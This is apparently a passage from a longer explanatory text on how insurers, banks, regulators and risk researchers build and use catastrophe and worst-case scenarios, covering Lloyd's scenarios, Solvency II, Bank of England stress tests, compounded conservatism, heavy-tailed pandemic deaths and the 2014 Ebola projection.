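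Lloyd's requires every syndicate to report its estimated losses from eleven compulsory events. Most are natural disasters, such as a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, a UK flood and two consecutive storms on the American Atlantic coast. The others involve terrorism and cyber risks. Lloyd's picks events to which most of the market could be exposed, and adds up the losses of all the syndicates. Each syndicate must also invent two scenarios for large losses that the standard list would miss. Syndicates report more specialised scenarios, such as an aviation collision or the loss of a major industrial complex, only if the estimated loss exceeds a threshold.

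The scenarios also limit how much business a syndicate can take on. Under Lloyd's *Cat risk reporting* guidelines, no scenario should cost a syndicate more than 80% of its capital plus expected profit before reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy), or more than 30% after it. A syndicate that relies heavily on reinsurance could meet the second limit but breach the first, which would leave it exposed if its reinsurers failed or disputed a claim after a disaster on that scale.

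Lloyd's selects these events by exposure and does not set them all at the same probability, so the losses are easy to add up across syndicates but hard to compare across scenarios. A fixed list also needs constant maintenance. Minutes in the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026) describe work in January on a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop". The association's *EMWG* minutes report that the cyber scenarios were due for a refresh and that members had trouble running the UK flood scenario in a newer commercial model. If a model represents an event poorly, a syndicate's loss estimate may depend more on how the syndicate works around the problem than on the policies it has written.

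### The 1-in-200-year standard

The European Union's Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016, set a probability for the worst case without specifying the event. They require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's losses with a probability of 99.5%. This is a value at risk with a return period of 200 years, and Britain has kept the standard since leaving the European Union. An insurer with exactly this much capital every year would have about a 12% chance of a loss exceeding its capital at some point in 25 years.

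Large insurers may use their own models, which simulate thousands of possible years, and read off the loss that only one year in 200 exceeds. Most others use a standard formula. It gives them a list of shocks, each meant to represent a 1-in-200-year event, such as a fall of 39% (before an adjustment for recent prices) in shares listed in developed countries. The insurer calculates its loss from each shock and then combines them. For two losses, *A* and *B*, with a correlation of *ρ*:

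capital = √(*A*² + *B*² + 2*ρAB*)

Suppose an insurer would lose €100 million from a market shock and €100 million from a wave of property claims. The formula sets the correlation between these two categories at 0.25, so the insurer needs about €158 million. If the two losses always happened together, it would need €200 million. The €42 million discount is reasonable in most years, but it depends on the claims and the market fall having separate causes. A catastrophe of the kind Coburn and colleagues describe would cause both, and the insurer would then need the full €200 million.

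The 200-year standard is a convention. Coburn and colleagues found that investment managers tend to look at 1-in-20-year losses, while some large reinsurers aim to survive a 1-in-1,000-year event. Switzerland instead uses the average loss in the worst 1% of years. For the port, that average would be $112 million, more than five times the Solvency II figure, even though a 1-in-100-year standard sounds more lenient than a 1-in-200-year one.

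In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also tested insurers by sending them new developments in an imaginary crisis over three weeks. The regulator treated the exercise as a "fire drill", according to the Lloyd's Market Association (2026), and was more interested in how firms responded than in whether their models were right. An insurer with enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss can still take too long to find out which claims it owes.

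### A "severe but plausible" recession

Bank regulators use stress tests to find out whether banks could keep lending through a deep recession. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a scenario for seven large banking groups, which together provide 75% of the banking system's lending to the British economy. In the scenario, geopolitical tension disrupts world trade and more than doubles the price of oil. Inflation rises to 10%, the central bank raises interest rates to 8% during a recession, and house prices fall by 28%.

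The Bank calls this scenario "severe but plausible" and stresses that it is not a forecast. Its staff begin with data on advanced economies since 1970. For each important variable, such as output or unemployment, they find the first percentile of past changes, a change so bad that only 1% were worse. They compare the results with the global financial crisis that began in 2007, then use judgement to adjust some shocks to reflect current risks.

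| UK variable | 2025 test | Previous test (2022/23) | Global financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output (GDP) | 5% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Peak unemployment | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Peak inflation | 10% | 17% | 4.8% |
| Central bank interest rate | 8% (peak) | 6% (peak) | 0.5% (lowest) |
| Fall in share prices | 48% | 45% | 40% |

The 2025 scenario differs most from the financial crisis in its interest rate. In the crisis, the Bank cut rates almost to zero, which helped people with mortgages to keep paying. In the test, borrowers lose their jobs while their payments go up. Central banks normally cut rates in a recession, so this combination would look arbitrary without the story about trade. It is plausible because a shortage of goods can cause inflation and a recession together.

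This method does not give the scenario a single return period. The chance that three variables would all reach their first percentile together would be one in a million if they were independent and one in 100 if they always moved together. Economic variables fall between these extremes, and the later adjustments change the scenario again. The Bank makes shocks larger when it thinks risks are building up and smaller when those risks have already caused damage. For example, British commercial property prices had fallen by about 20% from their 2022 peak before the test, so the scenario reduced them by only a further 35%, to about half of that peak. The Bank wants banks to build up capital in good times and use it in bad ones, but this approach means a bank's result can change from one test to the next even if its loans have not.

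Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025) reports that the banks passed and that none had to raise money. Their main capital ratio, which is their best-quality capital divided by their risk-weighted assets, fell from 14.5% to 11% in the scenario. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee attributed most of the remaining margin to banks having started with more capital than regulators required. In the same month, the Committee lowered the benchmark for system-wide capital requirements to around 13% of risk-weighted assets, on a slightly broader definition of capital, according to its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025).

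Deloitte, a consultancy, called its analysis *The Stress Test That Lost Its Bite*, although it noted that capital fell by the same amount as in the previous test. A pass offers reassurance that a bank could withstand this kind of recession, but is weaker evidence that it could withstand others. The Bank accepts this in *Stress testing non-systemic banks and building societies*, where it provides smaller lenders with scenarios published in July 2026. It says any single scenario "has its limits" and expects each firm to design stresses that would hit its own business hard. For example, a lender that finances only holiday homes faces different risks from one that finances shipping.

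Stress tests that examine each bank separately can also miss the harm banks do to each other. If every bank sells the same bonds to raise cash, the price falls further than any of them assumed. In June 2026 the Bank of England set out a scenario to study such interactions in private markets, which include private equity funds and private loans. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, more than 40 firms are taking part in the exercise, in which share prices fall by 35% and the British economy shrinks by 4%.

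### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts with the firm's failure and looks for scenarios that would cause it. An ordinary stress test estimates the loss from a given scenario, so its result depends on how severe a scenario the analyst chose.

Take an invented bank that can lose £3 billion before it breaches its minimum capital. It loses £50 million for each percentage point that house prices fall and £200 million for each point that unemployment rises. If *h* is the fall in house prices and *u* the rise in unemployment, the bank fails when:

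50*h* + 200*u* ≥ 3,000

If house prices fell by 28% and unemployment rose by four percentage points, which is close to the Bank of England's scenario, the bank would lose £2.2 billion but survive. It would fail if unemployment rose by eight points with the same fall in house prices, or if house prices fell by 40% and unemployment rose by five points. Many other combinations would also be just enough to make it fail. The analyst has to find the most plausible of them, decide whether it is too likely to tolerate, and change the business if it is.

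This is again the most credible case, with the firm's failure as the threshold of serious harm. Banks also fail in ways that a formula for loan losses leaves out. Depositors may withdraw their money because of a rumour, or a fraud may emerge just as a large borrower defaults. Starting with the failure gives a team a reason to look for such combinations.

The Bank of England used a reverse stress test in 2020, after the Covid-19 pandemic made its usual scenarios out of date. According to its *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*, it cross-checked the resulting judgement in 2021 with an ordinary test, which imposed a severe path for the economy from 2021 to 2025 on top of the shock that had already happened. A reverse test shows how bad conditions would have to get to cause failure, but somebody still has to judge how likely those conditions are. Managers who run a reverse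 test on their own firm also have an incentive to find only absurd ways for it to fail. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for the *most likely* route to failure and challenging the answer.

### Counting lost output

While insurers and banks measure their own losses, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies tries to measure the loss to the whole economy and to make scenarios for very different threats comparable.

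Coburn and colleagues begin with a taxonomy of more than 50 types of catastrophe, grouped by cause. They argue that truly new catastrophes are very rare. The scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised almost everyone, but people had recorded acts of terrorism for centuries, so a good list would already have included the category. They acknowledge that an analyst cannot use the list to work out how bad the next attack will be. It only helps analysts avoid leaving out a whole kind of threat.

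They then propose writing a scenario for each threat at a severity that the world has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. This makes a 1-in-100-year epidemic comparable with a 1-in-100-year trade embargo. They describe the figure as highly approximate, meant only to keep the scenarios from differing widely in likelihood. They point out that if 50 threats are independent, a company should expect one of these events about every two years, so a manager who dismisses each scenario as rare will still probably face several in a career.

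Next, the modellers vary the key assumptions. Kelly lists versions of a pandemic in which 43% of people are infected, the government responds poorly, the vaccine fails, or the last two happen together. The versions of a war last nine months, two years or five years. Only one version in each set can be at the 1% point of the curve. If a war at least as damaging as the nine-month version has a 1% chance of happening each year, one at least as damaging as the five-year version must be less likely.

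The Centre's measure of cost, GDP@Risk, is the output that the world loses over the first five years compared with what economists would otherwise have expected:

GDP@Risk = the sum over years 1 to 5 of (expected GDP − GDP after the catastrophe)

Kelly puts the GDP@Risk of the 2007–12 financial crisis at $20 trillion, or 6.8% of expected output. GDP@Risk counts losses over five years, which makes scenarios comparable but leaves out later losses when recovery is slow. The weak city that took eight years to recover lost $40 billion, about $34 billion of it within the first five years.

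*Putting it all Together* (Ruffle, 2017) describes how the Centre combined many such scenarios into one exceedance curve. Its modellers estimated the loss to each of 300 cities from 22 threats, at three levels of severity. In a war between Saudi Arabia and Iran, for example, Riyadh loses $44 billion if it mobilises but escapes attack, and $392 billion if enemy bombers target it. The whole war costs about $1 trillion and has an estimated return period of 600 years. On the combined curve, an event costing at least $1 trillion has a return period of eight years, because many other events could cause a loss that large. A loss of $22 trillion, slightly more than the financial crisis cost, has a return period of 200 years.

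The threats may not be independent, however. Kelly lists failure to account for combined or cascading disasters as one weakness of such models. Ruffle includes a table that scores how easily each threat could trigger each of the others, in which earthquakes score highly for causing tsunamis, power cuts and nuclear accidents. These scores are expert judgements, and turning them into probabilities is much harder.

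### One cyber attack at three levels of severity

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre used the same approach for a series of "systemic risk" scenarios, separate from the mandatory ones. *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) describes a cyber attack on a major payments system that disrupts businesses around the world.

| Severity | Stated probability | Global output lost over five years |
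|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion (inferred from the average) |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The $3.5 trillion in the headline is the probability-weighted average of the three losses, assuming one of these attacks happens. The chance of that is 3.94%, so the expected loss is about $140 billion, or one twenty-fifth of the headline figure. The worst-case loss is more than four times the headline figure.

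The time period is also unclear. Lloyd's says that the probabilities cover the next five years, but it also calls the 3.32% event a 1-in-30-year one. A 3.32% chance over five years would mean a return period of about 150 years. A Lloyd's glossary also equates the expected loss with the "average annual loss". The expected annual loss could therefore be $140 billion if the probabilities are annual, or about $28 billion if they cover five years, and an insurer would need to know which before setting a premium.

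Other scenarios in the series have larger losses. Extreme weather that causes food and water shortages costs between $3 trillion and $17.6 trillion, with an average of $5 trillion (Insurance Journal, 2023). *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, puts the cost of a major geopolitical conflict between $7.8 trillion and $50 trillion, with an average of $14.5 trillion, and estimates its probability from the number of wars of each size since 1947. Superpowers have not fought a direct, all-out war in that period, so the estimate for the largest kind of war must depend heavily on extrapolation from smaller ones.

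### What a loss in dollars leaves out

Critics object that these measures miss the worst thing about many disasters. A death affects GDP only through the person's lost work and spending, so a pandemic that killed mainly retired people could be a human catastrophe but do modest economic damage. *Human pandemic scenario*, from Lloyd's, puts the average loss at $13.6 trillion, close to the $14.5 trillion for the conflict, but these figures don't show which would kill more people. Rebuilding after a disaster even adds to GDP, although it only replaces what people had before.

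An insurer's own measures leave out even more, because they count only insured losses. By that standard, the Haitian earthquake was a minor event. Some systemic scenarios also involve losses far larger than insurers could cover. Insurers worldwide collected just over $9 billion in cyber premiums in the year before Lloyd's published its cyber scenario, and the average loss in that scenario was nearly 400 times that amount. Insurers can pay out more than a year's premiums, but not hundreds of times more.

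Insurers can reply that their measures serve a narrower purpose. A regulator checking whether an insurer can pay its claims needs an estimate of those claims, which uninsured losses do not affect. Deaths do count where life or employers' liability insurers have to pay for them. Lloyd's also presents its systemic scenarios as a way to draw attention to uninsured losses. Its chairman, Bruce Carnegie-Brown, called cyber risk "too substantial a risk for one sector to face alone". Lloyd's has a commercial interest in this message because it hopes to sell more cyber insurance, but the gap between premiums and possible losses is real.

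This reply works for capital standards, but governments and the public also read scenarios about the whole economy. Modellers could add an estimate of deaths to each severity level with little extra work. The Cambridge pandemic scenario, for example, already specifies how many people become infected, so modellers could apply an assumed death rate and report the deaths beside the lost output.

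## How scenario parameters drive estimates of expected harm

A modeller who adds deaths to a pandemic scenario has to assume a death rate, and that one number can affect the estimate more than everything else in the scenario. Expected harm depends on the numbers used to calculate each harm, on how severe a scenario the analyst is willing to include, and on whether each harm is multiplied by the probability of that same harm. A choice that looks defensible on any of these can change the result by a factor of ten or a hundred.

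### Population, illness and death

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives up to 840,000 deaths for the pandemic scenario in which half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die. With a population of about 67 million, the arithmetic is:

67 million × 0.50 × 0.025 = 837,500

The scenario also has 1.34 million people needing hospital treatment, based on the same calculation with a rate of 4% instead of 2.5%. At the same rates, a population of 60 million would have 750,000 deaths, the figure in the older influenza scenario that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released. The rise to 840,000 may therefore reflect little more than population growth.

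The table varies the other two factors, with the population fixed at 67 million.

| Share who fall ill | 0.1% of them die | 0.5% die | 2.5% die | 10% die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17,000 | 84,000 | 420,000 | 1.7 million |
| 50% | 34,000 | 170,000 | 840,000 | 3.4 million |
| 80% | 54,000 | 270,000 | 1.3 million | 5.4 million |

Doubling either the share of people who fall ill or the death rate among them doubles the deaths. The share who fall ill can at most double from 50%, but the death rate could in principle rise forty-fold from 2.5%. The register's scenario for a contained outbreak has a death rate of up to 25%, ten times the pandemic figure. An analyst with limited time would therefore usually do better to study how deadly the disease might be than to refine the estimate of how many fall ill.

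The share who fall ill also depends on how easily the disease spreads. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, where everybody mixes at random, the share of people infected, *z*, satisfies:

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

Here *R* is the number of people that each case infects at the start. If everyone who is infected falls ill, half the population falls ill when *R* is about 1.39. Lowering *R* to 1.2 reduces the share to 31% and the deaths to about 530,000. Measures that cut transmission by 13% would therefore prevent more than a third of the deaths, and measures that cut it by 28% would stop the epidemic from taking off. The UK Government assumes in its scenario that no such measure succeeds. Real epidemics are more complicated than this model, but that assumption greatly affects the estimated number of deaths.

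Multiplying averages is also accurate only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose two pandemics are equally likely. In one, 25% of people fall ill and 1% of them die. In the other, 75% fall ill and 4% of them die, perhaps because hospitals run out of beds. The averages are 50% and 2.5%, as in the government's scenario, but expected deaths come to about 1.09 million because the higher illness rate and the higher death rate occur together. Suppose instead that the deadlier disease spreads less because people who feel very ill stay at home, so the death rate among the ill is 4% when 25% fall ill and 1% when 75% do. The averages are unchanged, but expected deaths fall to about 590,000.

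### Caution on every factor

When engineers choose a pessimistic value for each of several factors and then multiply them, the caution compounds.

Suppose an estimate is the product of *k* independent factors. Each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and each has the same standard deviation, *σ*, on the log scale. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. An analyst who sets every factor at its 95th percentile therefore raises the logarithm of the product by 1.645*σ* each time, or 1.645*kσ* in total. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of that logarithm is only *σ*√*k*. The number of standard deviations above the median is:

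1.645*kσ* ÷ *σ*√*k* = 1.645√*k*

With four factors this comes to 3.29, or about the 99.95th percentile. The resulting value has about a one in 2,000 chance of being too low, rather than the one in 20 chance the analyst wanted.

The next table gives the results as multiples of the median of the product, assuming that the 95th percentile of each factor is three times its median.

| Number of factors | True 95th percentile | All factors at their 95th percentile | Chance that the true value is higher still |
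|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 9 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 27 | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 6 | 15 | 729 | 1 in 36,000 |

The error is larger for expected harm, which requires the mean. When the factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. For the four factors in the table, that mean is about 2.4 times the median, so an estimate of 81 times the median overstates expected harm 33-fold. Just three cautious assumptions may have led the 1962 reactor siting calculation to overstate doses by a factor of 50 to 500,000.

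In *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, Jamali (2015) found the same rapid divergence in calculations for a fictitious accident, and wrote that it is often larger than expert analysts expect. He recommends the mean as the best single value for an uncertain factor. In a skewed distribution, the mean moves towards higher percentiles as uncertainty grows, so an analyst who uses the mean automatically gets a more cautious number when they know less.

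The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) gives British nuclear operators' advice on this problem. If three factors are each set ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated radiation dose is 1,000 times too high, which most safety professionals would consider excessive. One operator's worst-case estimates of internal doses were about 200 times its best estimates. When staff reviewed the assumptions, they concluded that the best estimates were already cautious enough.

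The Forum recommends setting about two factors near their 95th percentiles and using the mean for the rest. In the four-factor example, this gives 14 times the median, at about the 98th percentile. This is still above the true 95th percentile, but far closer to it than 81 times the median.

Too much caution can make a plant less safe, according to the Safety Case Forum. If analysts exaggerate an accident, managers may order extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to radiation every year, or may delay dismantling an old building that is riskier to leave standing. In one case, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the plant installed a door lock that radiation would trigger. When staff tested the lock by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened because the fuel gave off too little radiation to trigger it.

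The operators who wrote this guide pay for the safety measures that a cautious analysis requires, so they have a financial interest in less caution. But they also warn against too little caution. One analyst, told that a building had had two fires in ten years, accepted that the causes had been dealt with and assumed one fire every 10,000 years.

If the factors all rise and fall together, setting each at its 95th percentile gives exactly the 95th percentile of their product, not an overestimate. At the port, the air tends to be still at night, when the town is usually asleep, so an analyst who treated these conditions as independent would underestimate how often they coincide. An average can also obscure a sudden jump in harm, which nuclear engineers call a cliff edge. A tsunami slightly higher than a sea wall may do far more damage than one slightly lower.

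### Where the scale of severity ends

Analysts who discard extreme scenarios risk underestimating expected harm. The size of the error depends on how quickly events become rarer as they become more harmful.

A Pareto distribution is a simple model of a heavy tail. If the smallest possible harm is 1, the probability that an event does more harm than *x* is *x*^(−*α*), where *α* is called the tail exponent. A low exponent means a heavy tail. Suppose the analyst includes nothing above a maximum harm, *H*. The probability density between 1 and *H* is then:

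*f*(*x*) = *αx*^(−*α*−1) ÷ (1 − *H*^(−*α*))

The term on the right rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Multiplying by *x* and integrating from 1 to *H* gives the average harm per event, for any *α* except 1:

mean = [*α* ÷ (1 − *α*)] × (*H*^(1−*α*) − 1) ÷ (1 − *H*^(−*α*))

| Largest harm included, *H* | Mean when *α* = 0.6 | Mean when *α* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 2.9 |
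| 10,000 | 58 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 375 | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 5,970 | 3.0 |

If harm follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, events at least ten times as harmful are about one thirty-second as likely. Each tenfold increase in the upper limit on harm therefore adds only about a third as much to the mean as the previous one. With an exponent of 0.6, such events are about a quarter as likely, so each increase adds about two and a half times as much as the previous one. In that case, the mean grows without bound as the analyst raises the limit.

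If an analyst cuts off the distribution of harm at 1,000 when the true limit is a million, the missing events account for 3% of the mean when the exponent is 1.5. When it is 0.6, they account for 94% of the mean, although they make up only 1.6% of all events. British planners exclude "highly unlikely extremes" from the reasonable worst case. Adding up such reasonable worst cases could still capture most of the expected harm from a risk with an exponent well above one, but would miss most of it if the exponent were below one.

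An exponent of one or less would make the mean infinite if harm had no limit. The economist Martin Weitzman based a well-known argument about climate policy on unbounded losses of this kind. The size of the population limits deaths from a pandemic, but the mean can still be hard to estimate. With an exponent of 0.6 and a limit of a million deaths, events with more than 100,000 deaths contribute 60% of the mean but make up only about one in 1,300 events. A historical record of a hundred events would probably contain none of them, so its average would be much too low.

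### The tail of pandemic deaths

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) that pandemic death tolls are heavy-tailed. They collected data on 72 epidemics and pandemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, covering about 2,500 years from the plague of Athens onward. They estimated a tail exponent below one, which would make the mean infinite if death tolls had no upper limit. The mean becomes finite once they account for the size of the world's population, but the average of past death tolls is a poor estimate of it. They concluded that governments should concentrate on the extremes and act early, while a new disease is still cheap to contain.

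The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same data in *Tail of the Distribution of Fatalities in Epidemics* (2021). He found that a Pareto tail was compatible with the evidence but that a lognormal distribution fitted equally well. He could not distinguish the statistics of simulated lognormal data from those of the real epidemics. A lognormal distribution has a finite mean even without a limit on deaths, so under it the most extreme pandemics would contribute less to expected harm.

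John Ioannidis and other critics of pandemic forecasting objected that a list of famous plagues leaves out many small outbreaks. Cirillo and Taleb have a fair answer to part of this objection, because their method estimates the tail from the largest events and the small ones barely affect it. But leaving out small outbreaks changes the estimated chance that a new outbreak will become a catastrophe, and an estimate of expected harm needs that chance as well as the shape of the tail.

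The data may never show which distribution is right, because they cover only 72 events, many of them known from rough ancient estimates. Planners could calculate expected deaths with both distributions and report the difference. If the two results differ by a factor of ten, the choice of distribution matters more than any improvement to the reasonable worst case.

### Matching the probability to the harm

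Matt Hancock's briefing papers in 2018 paired the yearly chance of *any* pandemic with the deaths from a very bad one. This mistake is easy to make whenever a type of event varies in severity. The expected harm is the probability of an event of that type multiplied by the average harm of such an event. An analyst who uses the worst-case harm instead overstates the expected harm by a factor of the worst-case harm divided by the average.

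At the port, the chance of some accident in a year is 10%, and the worst financial loss is $1,000 million. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of $100 million a year, 83 times the correct figure of $1.21 million.

Official definitions usually avoid the problem. In its 2023 register, the UK Government defined likelihood as the chance that the reasonable worst case itself would occur at least once in the period. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) likewise assesses likelihood and impact for the same scenario. In its guide to the 2026 register, the government describes likelihood more loosely, as the chance of "a risk" occurring.

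The pandemic figures leave some doubt about whether officials used the probability of any pandemic or only of one as severe as their scenario. A 3% yearly chance of any pandemic amounts to 14% over five years, which is within the 5–25% band that the register gives to its severe scenario. If only one pandemic in ten were that bad, the chance would be 1.4%, and the scenario would belong in the band below. The register's band may still be right, because the scenario assumes that no countermeasure works, and more pandemics would be that deadly without effective countermeasures. Officials could remove the doubt by publishing the chance of a pandemic at several levels of severity.

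The Safety Case Forum describes a practical way to include the most radioactive containers in an analysis without assuming that every container is like them. Its example uses records of 10,000 consignments of nuclear waste. The average consignment had a radioactivity of 0.3 gigabecquerels, and the highest had 29, nearly a hundred times as much. An analyst studying a dropped container could treat drops of the most radioactive 1% as a separate scenario, with a frequency equal to 1% of the frequency of all drops.

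The opposite mistake is to give the worst case the right probability but leave out all other scenarios. If the company at the port studied only the emptied tank, it would estimate its expected loss at about $40,000 a year instead of $1.21 million.

### One stress test with eleven climate scenarios

Two scenarios with the same name can have very different parameters. Banks and regulators use climate scenarios to estimate how a shift away from fossil fuels would affect companies, and they often choose a scenario by its temperature target. *Impact of climate scenario choices on climate financial risk assessment* (Tang, Cervenka and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of scenario matters by running the same stress test on 3,419 power companies under eleven scenarios.

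Six of the scenarios keep global warming below 2°C, and the other five reach net zero emissions by 2050. They come from four providers, whose models differ in, for example, how fast coal declines and how much nuclear power countries build. In each run, companies follow their existing path until a policy shock in 2030 forces them towards the target. The test then estimates the change in each company's net present value, which is what its expected future profits are worth today.

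In the main statistical test, 14 of the 15 pairs of below-2°C scenarios gave significantly different results, as did all ten pairs of net-zero scenarios. The ranking of companies was much more consistent across scenarios, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.96. A bank might therefore get a similar list of its most exposed customers from any of the scenarios, but its estimate of how much it could lose would depend on which one it used.

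The estimates differed most for particular technologies. Wind and solar companies gained value in every scenario, though for some of them the gap between the highest and lowest gain exceeded 1,000 percentage points under the below-2°C target. Most coal, oil and gas companies lost value. Nearly all nuclear and hydroelectric companies gained value in some scenarios and lost value in others with the same target.

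Tang and colleagues also estimated each company's probability of default, the chance that it fails to repay its debts. These estimates differed less between scenarios, partly because the calculation combines all of a company's technologies, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Tang and colleagues describe the typical differences in company value as $4 million to $8 million, but these figures look like values of a rank-based test statistic rather than amounts of money.

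The stress test itself may account for some of the variation. It penalises companies whose plans fall short of what a scenario requires, which can turn a small difference between scenarios into a large difference in value, especially for nuclear and hydroelectric power. The researchers also excluded companies with constant production forecasts, because these would have responded in nearly the same way. A different test or a broader sample might have produced less variation.

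Results for wind, solar, oil and gas companies varied less across the net-zero scenarios. Tang and colleagues infer that stricter climate policy reduces market risk, but the evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. A tight limit on emissions leaves modellers fewer ways to meet the target, so their results converge, but those results could all be wrong. Tang and colleagues' advice to report a range of results instead of a single value is much better supported.

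### The Ebola projection of 2014

By the end of August 2014, health authorities had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014) that the two worst-affected countries, Liberia and Sierra Leone, would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. They thought the true number might be 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the total to 1.4 million. KFF, an American health policy organisation, called this the model's worst case in *Measuring the Impact of Ebola*.

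The projection depended mainly on how fast cases grew. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The combined total had to double about six times, or once every 18 days, to go from the 8,000 cases projected for the end of September to 550,000 in January. If each doubling had taken 25 days, the January total would have been about 180,000. A parameter that sets a growth rate has far more influence than one that only multiplies the result, and its influence increases with the length of the projection.

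The correction factor of 2.5 was also uncertain. Meltzer and colleagues obtained it by comparing the number of hospital beds their model predicted for one day in August with an expert estimate of the number in use. They warned that the factor could change over time and that patients turned away from full treatment centres might distort it.

Meltzer and colleagues checked the model against reports from the first half of September, about two weeks after the data they had used to fit it. Its estimates were 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. This was good accuracy over two weeks, but it is weak evidence for the accuracy of a projection of nearly five months. They suggested that three months might be a more appropriate limit.

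They also modelled what would happen if people did act. If about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or safely isolated elsewhere by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. Each 30-day delay in starting would roughly triple the peak number of new cases per day. They wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments carried out the measures just announced.

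Liberia had reported 8,012 Ebola cases by 27 December 2014. The projection for that date without further action had been about 226,000, or 28 times as many, according to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). Sierra Leone had reported more cases than projected, 9,409 against about 7,600. If growth can speed up, assuming that nothing will change does not set an upper limit, even though it may look like a worst case.

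The CDC explained in its *Questions and Answers* (2015) that the earlier estimates described what could happen if nobody did anything to slow the disease. Since then, health workers had opened treatment units, handed out home care kits and taught communities how to protect themselves, and people had changed their behaviour. This is a fair defence against the charge that the forecast failed, because the researchers had stated the assumption from the start. Projecting the effects of inaction can also help prevent them, if it persuades governments to send help.

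The defence is weaker if someone treats the gap between 226,000 and 8,012 as the number of cases that outside help prevented. People who see their neighbours dying tend to avoid the sick and change how they bury the dead, even without outside help. In *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, other modellers tried to allow for this by letting the rates of hospital admission, infection among health workers and safe burial change over time.

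Nobody attached a probability to the 1.4 million cases, so planners could not use the figure to calculate expected harm.

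## Choosing and using worst cases when probabilities are unknown

Planners who receive a scenario without a probability, like the Ebola projection, still have to decide whether to take it seriously and how to respond. Philosophers and economists have proposed ways to make both decisions without probabilities. These methods are useful, but their results depend heavily on which scenarios someone has already judged plausible.

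### Possible, plausible and probable

Plausibility is harder to define than possibility or probability. People usually call a scenario plausible if it has a believable causal story and its chance doesn't seem negligible, but they rarely say how small a chance is negligible.

Details that make a scenario more believable can lead people to overestimate its probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that this would happen *and* the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although adding a condition can never make an event more likely. The invasion made the break in relations seem more plausible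 by giving a reason for it. Scenario writers also add detail to make their scenarios plausible, so their readers can make the same mistake.

A single probability can also hide how much evidence there is for it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) gives the example of a statistician who has flipped a coin 100 times and a pundit who knows nothing about two obscure sports teams, both of whom forecast 50:50. In possibility theory, a forecaster gives each outcome a degree of possibility, which acts roughly as an upper limit on its probability. The statistician can then mark the coin forecast as fully endorsed, and the pundit can mark the match forecast as a product of ignorance. This tells a cautious reader that the worst-case odds for the match could be worse than 50:50.

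### Sorting scenarios without probabilities

In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz sorts scenarios by what analysts have shown about them. In his terms, analysts "verify" a possibility by showing that it is consistent with background knowledge, and "falsify" it by showing that it is inconsistent. Many scenarios that people have described remain undecided because nobody has shown either.

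At the invented port, the emptied tank is a verified possibility because the gas is there and tanks are known to split. A release of more gas than the site holds is a falsified possibility. If a chemist suggests that the gas might react with sea spray to form something far more toxic, and nobody has tested this, that scenario is undecided.

If analysts count only verified possibilities, they can miss a danger because nobody has studied it. If they count everything that nobody has ruled out, they must include any invented disaster that nobody has disproved. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, argues that scientists can avoid this dilemma by reporting finer grades of possibility. Analysts at a port, for example, could report both the worst case they have verified and the worst one they have not ruled out. The town might then build a wall for the first and pay for a laboratory test of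 the second. TEPCO's managers, by contrast, treated a great tsunami off Fukushima as if someone had ruled it out, when the possibility was at the very least undecided.

In *Worst Cases* (2006), the sociologist Lee Clarke contrasts "probabilism", or asking how likely a disaster is, with "possibilism", or asking what would happen if it occurred. He wants possibilism to supplement probabilities rather than replace them. His case is strongest for emergency services, because knowing how unlikely a power cut was does not help a hospital that has lost its power. It is weaker as a guide to spending, because there are far more possible disasters than any budget could cover.

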